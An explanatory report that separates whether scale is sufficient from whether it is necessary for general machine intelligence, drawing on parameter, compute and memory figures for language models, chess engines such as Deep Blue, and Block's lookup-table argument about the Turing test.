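# Is scale necessary or sufficient for general machine intelligence?

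## What scale and general intelligence mean here

In artificial intelligence, scale is the amount of some resource that a system uses, such as how many adjustable numbers it contains or how much text it learned from. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to handle most of the mental work that people can handle. People often confuse the claim that a large enough system would be generally intelligent with the claim that no small system could be. Either claim could be true without the other. One method might succeed at enormous size while another succeeds at a tiny one, or every intelligent system might turn out to be large even though size alone is not enough. Judging either claim requires knowing which resource has to be large and what a system has to do to count as intelligent.

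### How a language model works

Most of the dispute concerns neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

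A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven words for every ten tokens. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

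Training sets the parameters, which start out random. For each batch of text, the training program runs the model, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more likely. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible on real text. Developers usually follow this stage with further training on conversations and on problems whose answers a program can check.

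Inference means using the model after training, with its parameters fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

### Five resources

"Scale" can refer to any of five things, and a system may be large in one and small in another.

- Parameters: the count of adjustable numbers in the model.
- Training data: the number of tokens the model learns from.
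- Training compute: the arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into creating the model.
- Inference compute: the operations that go into producing its answers.
- External storage: text or data outside the parameters that the system can fetch while it answers, by a web search for example. Fetching it is called retrieval.

Inference compute and external storage can grow while the model stays the same. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports scores for a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download and run) on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The model scored 23.9% without tools, 44.9% with web search, a browser and a program for running code, and 51.0% in a mode that makes eight attempts in parallel and merges them. The runs with tools also had far more room to reason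 (up to 120 steps of 48,000 tokens each, against a cap of 96,000 tokens without tools), so looking things up does not explain the whole gain from 23.9% to 44.9%. All three scores came from the same parameters, so a claim that the model's ability is a product of its size needs to specify which score it refers to.

A model's parameter count can mean its total parameters, which are all the numbers in the model, or its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. The two differ in mixtures of experts, which include many of the largest models. Some layers of these models consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report, describes a model with 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, since each token passes through only 8 of 384 routed experts. The two counts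 can change independently. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes increasing the number of experts in a Korean model from 192 to 256, which brought the total to 688 billion parameters, while keeping the active count at 33 billion.

Moonshot's small-scale experiments suggest that the idle parameters improve performance. With the active count fixed, a larger pool of experts consistently lowered the loss. *Kimi K2* estimates that increasing the pool from 8 to 48 times the active number reduces the training compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69.

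### Two rules of thumb

A parameter's work on one token is to multiply an input and add the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Running a model therefore costs about

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

Training runs the model forward in the same way, then works backward through it to find how each parameter should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two operations plus four makes six:

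training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Both rules come from Kaplan and colleagues, who worked with models that use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture of experts, both rules should use the number of active parameters. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, counts one operation per parameter at inference where Kaplan's group counts two, so two estimates can differ by a factor of two only because they count operations differently.

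The 3-billion-parameter example is *SmolLM3*, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, represents the trillion-parameter class. The compute and memory figures below are calculated from these parameter and token counts.

| | 3-billion-parameter model | Trillion-parameter model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3 billion | 1.04 trillion | about 350 |
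| Active parameters | 3 billion | 32.6 billion | about 11 |
| Training tokens | 11.2 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 1.4 |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 15 |
| Inference compute per token | 6 billion FLOP | 65 billion FLOP | about 11 |
| Memory at 16 bits per parameter | 6 GB | 2.1 TB | about 350 |
| Memory at 4 bits per parameter | 1.5 GB | 0.52 TB | about 350 |

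Depending on which resource is measured, the larger model is about 350 times larger, 15 times larger, 11 times larger, or barely larger at all. Using its total parameters in the training rule would put its training compute at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 32 times too high. The smaller model can also match the larger one's inference compute by writing eleven tokens for every one the larger model writes.

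A rough check suggests that the training figure for the small model is plausible. Hugging Face used 384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days, so each chip would have averaged about 250 trillion operations per second. The H100 is the successor to the A100, which Boaz Barak says has a peak of about 300 trillion.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The 3-billion-parameter model took roughly two thirds of that. It has a fifty-eighth of the parameters, but the training rule implies that it was trained on some 37 times as much text. A model that is small to store and run can still take a lot of compute to train.

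The inference rule underestimates compute for long texts because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In Moonshot's design, doubling the number of attention heads, the components that do this work, would have raised inference compute by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. At such lengths, the actual compute per token is therefore well above 2 × active parameters.

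Memory, unlike compute, depends on total parameters, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Developers often train at 16 bits per parameter and then save space by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Actual file sizes are close to the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. One version of the weights in ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* averages 4.06 bits per parameter and takes up 485 GiB (521 GB). Moonshot's own release is somewhat bigger because it rounds only the expert layers to 4 bits. Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives its size as 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB, or about 8 bits per parameter, for the original Kimi K2. These figures cover only the parameters, and the model needs more memory for the text it is working on.

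In this report, a "small model" has up to roughly 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 15 GB, which is about the practical limit for one consumer computer in 2026. The largest models keep growing. Moonshot's April 2026 model, Kimi-K2.6, has a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active, according to NVIDIA's model page. The K3 weights take 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

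### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a model's loss from the amount of a resource. Researchers derive it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. In a power law, each doubling of the resource multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters the factor was 0.95, so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 16%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fairly describes this as diminishing returns. Kaplan's group saw no bend in the curves over the range they tested, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A scaling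 law predicts an average over tokens. It has no term for arithmetic, planning or any other skill, so it does not predict which abilities appear at a given loss.

The scaling hypothesis goes much further than the scaling laws. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published in 2020 in response to GPT-3. GPT-3 kept an old and simple design but was 117 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to fade by about 100 billion parameters, and they had not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had built into it. From this Gwern argued for an idea that a few neural-network pioneers had held for decades, that simple units and learning algorithms produce intelligence when given enough varied experience and compute. The hypothesis has strong and weak versions,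 and the evidence GPT-3 added for any of them was one more point on a rising curve and one unexpected ability. Gwern conceded that the idea is hard to prove before somebody has built such a system.

### What counts as generally capable

For both claims, a system is generally capable if it can learn and perform most human cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This working definition is fairly modest, since it doesn't require physical abilities or consciousness. It also doesn't require the system to be cheap enough to deploy widely, which Boaz Barak counts as one of four things people mean by "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

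Other definitions agree that general intelligence requires breadth but differ on how to measure it. The "Levels of AGI" framework, discussed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a profile over ten mental faculties instead of a single score, with the median of a human sample on all ten as one threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scheme, which assesses whether a system can match a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, adapts the tests psychologists use for them, and gives each ability 10 points out of 100.

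Their results show why a high score on one kind of test is not enough to establish general intelligence. GPT-5, a 2025 model that others have since overtaken, earned all 10 points in mathematics and all 10 in reading and writing. It earned none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it has just learned, and 57 overall. Because the overall score is an average, a strong ability can offset a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats generality as adequate performance in every domain, because in people a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs the rest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the psychometric definition as requiring parity across the whole profile of abilities. The working definition says "most" tasks, so it allows some gaps, but a system that cannot retain anything new falls short on the part about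 learning.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single test tells an examiner a good deal about a person. This may not hold for machines. Boaz Barak recalls that early AI researchers wrongly assumed a program good enough to become world chess champion would have to be generally intelligent. He thinks top marks on IQ or college-admission tests are no better evidence of general intelligence in a machine than chess is. More recently, *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters scored 97.1 on a 2026 mathematics competition but 72.9 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's developers say it has not replaced the leading general-purpose models.

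A test of separate questions is also a poor measure of how well a model handles long tasks. Boaz Barak points out that a model with a 5% chance of error per answer does very well on an exam but may still go wrong in a conversation of more than twenty steps. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, it completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. People notice and correct many of their own mistakes at work, and a generally capable system would have to do the same on tasks it wasn't trained for.

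## The claim that scale suffices and the claim that it is required

Both claims are general statements about AI systems, but they cover different systems. The sufficiency claim is about everything that one method produces above a certain size. The necessity claim is about every generally capable system of some kind, whatever method produced it. In full:

- Sufficiency: there is an amount s of a resource such that every system that method m produces with at least s of it is generally capable.
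- Necessity: every generally capable system in class K uses at least an amount s* of a resource.

In symbols, r(x) is the amount of the resource that system x uses, and G(x) means that x is generally capable:

sufficiency: ∃s ∀x [(m produces x and r(x) ≥ s) → G(x)]

necessity: ∀x in K [G(x) → r(x) ≥ s*]

Only a large system without general intelligence could disprove the claim that scale is sufficient, and only a small system with general intelligence could disprove the claim that scale is necessary.

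Neither claim implies the other. Suppose one known method produces generally capable systems whenever training compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP, and another, not yet discovered, does so at 10²². Then scale is sufficient with the known method, but the claim that at least 10²⁵ FLOP is necessary is false. Now suppose the known method fails at every scale and the only method that works needs 10²⁸ FLOP. Then the claim that at least 10²⁵ FLOP is necessary is true, but scale is not sufficient with the known method.

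If both claims are true of the same resource, and K includes a system that m produced with exactly s of that resource, then the minimum, s*, cannot be larger than the sufficient amount, s. Proof that some size is enough would therefore set an upper bound on the minimum size, but not a lower bound.

### What makes the claims empty

Neither claim has a definite meaning unless "scale" refers to a specific resource, because one model can have far more parameters than another but only slightly more training data.

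Without a specified threshold s, the necessity claim is trivial, because any capable neural network has at least one parameter. The sufficiency claim becomes nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer every failure by saying that s must be higher. If they set s beyond the scale of any system that could exist, the claim is true only because no system can reach it.

The method and the class K matter as much. If any method is allowed, it could be writing down the answer to every possible question in advance, which isn't what people mean by scaling up AI. If K is too narrow to include any generally capable system, then "every generally capable system in K is large" is vacuously true. If K is wide enough to include human brains, the claim has to be true of brains too.

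Gwern listed several ways in which the claim that scale suffices might fail for language models. The models might level off at poor performance whatever their size, or keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. In either case, no scale would be sufficient. Alternatively, training might need more text than exists, or models 100 orders of magnitude larger. A sufficient scale would then exist, but nobody could reach it. Proving that the text will run out would therefore refute the claim that scale suffices at a feasible size, but not the claim that it suffices in principle.

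Gwern also estimated a threshold in 2020, while calling the extrapolation irresponsible. If GPT-3's error in predicting text was twice a person's, the scaling curve would reach the human level at 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. That is about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Gwern estimated would cost about $10 trillion in 2020. However, this threshold is for human-level text prediction, and concluding that it would also bring general capability requires a further argument.

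### Chess as a worked example

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. The number of positions it searches per second measures its inference compute. In this example, grandmaster-level play can stand in for general capability.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, over searches longer than a minute. Its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report this figure in *Deep Blue*, along with speeds of about 100 million in tactical positions, close to 200 million in quiet ones, and a highest sustained speed of 330 million. The better-known figure of 200 million is the right order of magnitude but too high for the match average. Slides from Hot Chips, a conference on chip design,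 give it as an average, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* attributes roughly the same number to IBM.

Twelve years later, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 entered a tournament in Buenos Aires on an HTC phone with a 528 MHz processor. It won nine games and drew one, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). HIARCS made the program's chess engine and ChessBase published the program, so both had a product to sell, but HIARCS also published the full table of results and the moves of all ten of the phone's games. The phone scored 9.5 points, and a human player would have needed 7.3 for a grandmaster norm, one of the results that count towards the title.

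Both companies also give the phone a performance rating of 2938, which HIARCS compares favourably with Kasparov's peak rating. The number follows from a standard formula in the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results:

performance rating = average rating of opponents + 400 × log₁₀(points won ÷ points lost)

The ten opponents' ratings averaged 2427, and a score of 9.5 out of 10 adds 400 × log₁₀(9.5 ÷ 0.5), or about 511, for a performance rating of 2938. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered it to about 2809. A rating that changes by about 130 when the score changes by half a point is too imprecise for a comparison with Kasparov, and the strongest opponent was rated only 2522. The tournament is good evidence of grandmaster strength but provides little evidence about any higher level.

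The phone's search speed is harder to confirm. The usual figure, about 20,000 positions a second, comes from a discussion on the engine's own forum, and neither HIARCS nor ChessBase published a speed with the result. The processor's clock speed sets a rough limit. At 1,000 clock cycles per position, which would be fast for a chess program on a general-purpose chip, the phone would have searched 528,000 positions a second. Deep Blue's match average was about 240 times that, and about 6,300 times the forum figure. The claim that the phone searched "thousands" is therefore plausible but not well documented, and Deep Blue was much faster either way.

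A necessity claim such as "every program of grandmaster strength searches at least 100 million positions a second" is therefore false. But the result depends on the level of play required. The Buenos Aires tournament does not settle whether a program must search that fast to beat the reigning world champion, though other evidence bears on this. Hsu (1999), one of Deep Blue's designers, thought in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a single chip searching about 30 million positions a second might defeat the champion from a desktop computer or a laptop. In 2006, a program running on a commercially available desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion.

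Scale sufficed for Deep Blue's particular method, which included a great deal of chess knowledge. The 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. For the rematch, which Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, IBM more than doubled the number of chess chips. But Campbell and colleagues had already judged the search good enough, and they spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Because speed and knowledge improved together, the rematch cannot show that speed alone would have been enough.

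The designers' account also suggests why the first machine to succeed was so large. They wanted "insurance" against simple errors, so Deep Blue explored every sequence of moves to a minimum depth. They left out null-move pruning, a shortcut for skipping unpromising lines, partly because they thought the machine was fast enough without it. The size of a first success partly reflects the computing power its builders had, so it is a poor guide to the minimum size needed. Gwern made the general point in 2020 that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". Chess is a single narrow task, though, and machines with general intelligence may not shrink in the same way.

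### Which observations bear on which claim

The table takes a method m and a class K that includes the systems m produces.

| Observation | Sufficiency of method m | Necessity for class K |
|---|---|---|
| A large system from m is not generally capable | Rules out thresholds up to its size | No bearing |
| A large system from m is generally capable | Supports the claim at that size | Consistent with it, but no test of it |
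| A small system in K is generally capable | Cannot refute it | Refutes any threshold above its size |
| A small system in K is not generally capable | Rules out only small thresholds, and only if m produced it | Weak support |

The support in the last row is weak because the necessity claim covers every possible small system in K, including those nobody has tried to build. Even many failures may only show that the builders used the wrong method. A single working system would refute the claim for every threshold above its size.

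People often mistake evidence about one claim for evidence about the other. If the largest language models stopped improving tomorrow, that would count against the claim that scaling up their method is sufficient, but it would give no reason to think that a small model could do better. A generally capable model with 3 billion parameters would refute many claims about how many parameters are necessary, while leaving open whether scaling up the usual method also works. It could even support the claim that scale suffices, if the usual method had produced it and systems built with that method never got worse with size.

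Whether that small model refutes the claim that scale is required also depends on which resource "scale" refers to. If developers made it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a much larger model, it would refute the claim that a generally capable system needs many parameters to run, but not the claim that creating one takes a lot of training compute, since the process included training the larger model.

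### Who holds which position

Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is the claim that scale suffices once researchers have an architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly and keep enlarging. On this view, they can then simply train bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Even in this version, scale is not enough by itself, because researchers need the architecture first.

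Gwern suggested that scale is necessary for creating models but not for running them. Gwern expected that developers could compress a finished model into student models as small as a hundredth of its size, so running one would not require as many parameters. Gwern wrote that attempts to create small models without first training big ones looked "increasingly futile". The claim about creating models is loose, because Gwern was judging the research of 2020, stated no threshold, and expected the cost of any given level of performance to keep falling.

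Gwern contrasts this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he ascribes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and especially to its co-founder Demis Hassabis. On this view, researchers have to invent the right algorithms, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. The modules will be very large and expensive by the standards of 2020, but size cannot replace the work of inventing them. Scale is therefore required, but scaling up existing methods does not suffice. The view also implies that scaling up a future method would suffice, since going from a system as intelligent as a rat to a human-level one is supposed to take more of the same. All this is Gwern's description of DeepMind's thinking, not DeepMind's own statement.

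People who expect general intelligence to come from a different, more compact kind of algorithm fall in the cell where neither claim is true. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, is one of them. In the grid, "suffices" means that scaling up existing neural-network methods is enough.

| | Large scale is required | Large scale is not required |
|---|---|---|
| Scale suffices | Gwern, on the compute for creating a system | Gwern, on the parameters for running one |
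| Scale does not suffice | The view that Gwern ascribed to DeepMind in 2020 | Byrnes |

Many people have taken a position on only one of the claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. This puts him in the bottom row but in neither column, because it leaves open whether scale is required. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a small reasoning model that looks up its facts. His proposal puts him in the right-hand column for parameters only, and it is compatible with either row.

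The computer scientist Francesca Rossi is another example. Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, describes a survey in which most of the AI researchers surveyed believed that deep learning alone would not lead to AGI. Rossi, a past president of the association that published the survey, agrees and wants to combine neural networks with explicit rule-based reasoning. Such a hybrid might be huge or tiny. The survey result, as Brodsky reports it, is evidence of what researchers think about sufficiency, but it does not support the case for small models.

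### Other meanings of "strong" and "weak"

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen text falls as a power law of training compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as that error falls.

| | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|
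| Gwern | Researchers must invent the right algorithms, then scale them | Scaling up a suitable architecture is enough |
| Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | Error falls as a power law of compute | New abilities emerge unpredictably as error falls |

Someone who accepts the power law in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak hypothesis may well reject Gwern's weak hypothesis, because the power law implies nothing about whether researchers need new algorithms. Gwern's weak and strong hypotheses are rival accounts of how to build AGI, so the weak one isn't a milder form of the strong one.

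Neither pair of terms corresponds to sufficiency and necessity. The power law describes error, not capability. The emergence of new abilities is not enough for sufficiency, because a model could keep gaining abilities forever without having most human ones. A necessity claim would have to rule out a small system that reaches the same abilities in some other way, and neither of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's hypotheses does this.

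Their main argument is that the power law is falsifiable and the emergence hypothesis is not, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. This seems slightly too strong. If developers trained a long series of ever larger models and the error kept falling while no new ability appeared, most people would count that against the hypothesis. But the complaint does apply to any sufficiency claim without a threshold, including the one in Gwern's essay. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn.

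The remedy is to name the ability and the size in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the tests need justification, because tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A prediction could therefore fail because of a problem with the test.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

A popular compromise is that scale is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. This is obviously true if it means only that a network needs parameters to do anything and that a trillion random parameters are useless without training. Nobody in the debate disputes either point, so this reading doesn't help resolve it.

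A more interesting version might be that every generally capable AI system takes at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that language models trained only to predict text will not become generally capable at any size. Either part could be false, so the claim isn't trivial. The two parts have to cover different groups of systems. If the first part also covered only text-predicting language models, the second would make it trivially true, because none of those models would be generally capable and so none could be a counterexample.

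The usual evidence that scale is necessary but not sufficient is that large models outperform small ones and that even the largest still make elementary mistakes. The comparison usually involves models built in much the same way, so it leaves out small systems built differently, which a general claim of necessity has to cover. The mistakes show at most that the method has not produced general intelligence at the sizes tried so far. It takes a separate argument to show that no size would be enough, or that nobody could afford to reach the size required.

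## Whether a large enough lookup table would be intelligent

A lookup table that stores an answer for every possible input is the limiting case of getting intelligence from size alone. The system only has to find the right entry, much as a person finds a name in a phone book, so everything it can do comes from what it stores. If such a table could converse competently on any subject, enough storage would produce intelligent behaviour with almost no processing. Philosophers disagree about whether the table would also be intelligent.

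The dispute grew out of the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think very differently from a person.

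In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out a weakness in Turing's definition of thinking (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). In principle, someone could design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. With a suitable "dictionary" of this kind, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in the ordinary sense. Shannon and McCarthy believed that a definition of thinking had to include something about how a machine arrives at its responses.

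### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned this remark into a detailed argument. His machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, holds a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. It works as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
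2. A very large team goes through them all and keeps those in which everything the second speaker types is sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what one particular person would type, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The team records these conversations on tape.
4. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second remark.
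5. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three remarks so far, picks one and types out the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block also describes a smaller version, which stores the conversations as a tree. The team writes one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge might type next, and so on. The tree therefore branches only at the judge's remarks.

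In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) gives a sample conversation between a judge and a table-lookup program posing as Aunt Bertha. The judge remarks on the sunshine, and Aunt Bertha answers that the forecast was for rain. When the judge admits to lying, she guesses that she has passed the first part of the test. Her last reply makes sense because the program looks up the whole conversation so far, not only the latest remark. The table would also have to store the timing of each reply. Otherwise a judge could unmask the program by noticing that it divides 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it adds 347 and 702.

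Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, he credits the team member who thought of it.

### The argument premise by premise

Block's target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He refers to a capacity because a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, can be intelligent without showing it. His argument runs:

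1. If intelligence is this capacity, then everything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not this capacity.
5. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every possible conversation although only one of them is intelligent, and the difference would lie in how they produce their behaviour.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It rules out intelligence only in systems that produce behaviour in certain ways, such as the machine's use of a lookup table, so Martians with mental machinery very different from ours could still be fully intelligent.

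An obvious objection to premise 2 is that the machine fails once a conversation runs past its time limit. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He adds that the team could in principle prepare a table for conversations of any given length.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant until the onlookers discover the method. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had formed by cosmic accident, so the borrowed answers are not the whole problem. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence needs, but admits he cannot say exactly what this richness is. The premise therefore rests mainly on a strong and widely shared intuition that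 such a simple mechanism is not intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals this. If the paper is right, the example cannot establish psychologism. One such sign in the machine's behaviour would be that a table compiled last year can't give informed answers about this year's news. Block answers that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for decades, since ignorance of current events doesn't make a castaway stupid.

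### How large the table would be

English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of plausible texts. A judge who types 600 characters, or about 100 words, could therefore produce any of about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, plausible texts. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a lookup table with an entry for each text would have to store about 10¹⁰⁰ entries per atom.

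This is an underestimate for Block's machine, which must also respond sensibly when the judge types something implausible. Other estimates count different things, but all of them far exceed what the atoms in the universe could store. One comes from *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on whether a giant lookup table could replace a mind.

| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per character | Plausible texts of 600 characters | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
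| McDermott | Possible remarks of up to 500 characters, mostly common words | 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ |
| *GAZP vs. GLUT* | Conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, using 850 words | 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ |
| Block | Conversations of 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ choices for each | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| McDermott | Conversations with 50 remarks by the judge | about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ |

McDermott prints the last figure as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but raising his 10³⁶⁷ to the fiftieth power gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

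Block suggests ways to shrink the table, including limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words. The estimate in *GAZP vs. GLUT* already uses that vocabulary. Storing the conversations as a tree helps more, because the table then needs only one reply to each possible remark by the judge. That roughly halves the exponent, but 10²⁹³ entries are still far too many. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, though he thinks they might postpone it long enough for a machine to match an ordinary, easily distracted person.

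McDermott objects that the tricks for shrinking the table turn it into a different kind of machine. Suppose the judge gives a name and later asks for it back. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program could store the name in one memory location and use a single branch for all names, but it would be doing a little computation. To shrink the table enough for it to exist, its builders would have to add much more computation, including ways to represent knowledge and follow a topic, and would therefore be doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence.

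In 2009, the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave an example using addition. Suppose a machine has to add any twenty ten-digit numbers. Each number has about 10¹⁰ possible values, so a table of all the sums needs about 10²⁰⁰ entries. The method children learn needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Adding all twenty numbers to a running total, one column at a time from right to left, takes about two hundred small steps. A twenty-first number would make the table about ten billion times larger, while the method would stay the same and need only one more round of addition.

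### What passing a test proves

Block replies to the problem of size that his argument requires only a logically possible machine. If intelligence is defined as a capacity for sensible conversation, a single conceivable exception refutes the definition, even if no universe like ours could contain it. He adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head-sized space.

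Physical limits matter a great deal to what a judge may conclude from a real conversation. McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being roughly the smallest distance that has meaning in current physics. If each cube held one entry, the universe could store a table for about 616 characters of questioning. A judge speaking quickly, at 1,000 characters a minute, would exhaust the table in 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only ten characters.

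Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the limit further by allowing for communication time, since an entry stored too far away can't reach the judge before the reply is due. A blog post announcing the result, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test that any such machine could pass at "no more than a few seconds", compared with the five minutes of questioning in Turing's best-known forecast.

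In his 2007 paper, Shieber concedes Block's logical point that a table could conceivably pass the test, so passing does not strictly entail intelligence. He proposes treating the test as something like an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions. Each further question reduces the chance of error, though never to zero.

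Shieber illustrates this with a dartboard that is partly red. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land on red, then red very probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, a machine that gives sensible replies to at least three quarters of k randomly chosen questions probably could have answered at least half of all possible questions. The chance of being wrong about this is at most

e^(−k/16),

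which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Luck therefore cannot explain a long run of good answers, and the size limit rules out a complete table as the explanation. What remains is a machine with a general capacity for sensible conversation that has not memorised every reply.

The calculation assumes that the judge picks questions at random from all possible questions, but human judges have favourite subjects, and a machine could be well prepared for those. This weakens the inference from a few short conversations more than from many long ones with different judges. Shieber acknowledges that, even in ideal conditions, defeating Block's objection does not establish that passing is sufficient for intelligence, because some other objection might succeed.

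### The growth of the table

If the intuition against the table is sound, it may depend on how the machine's size grows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a version of this to Block at a conference in 1978. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. On Dennett's amended definition, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without such an explosion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed a similar idea in 2011 using complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its length. A conversation table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program that works out its replies may grow slowly or not at all.

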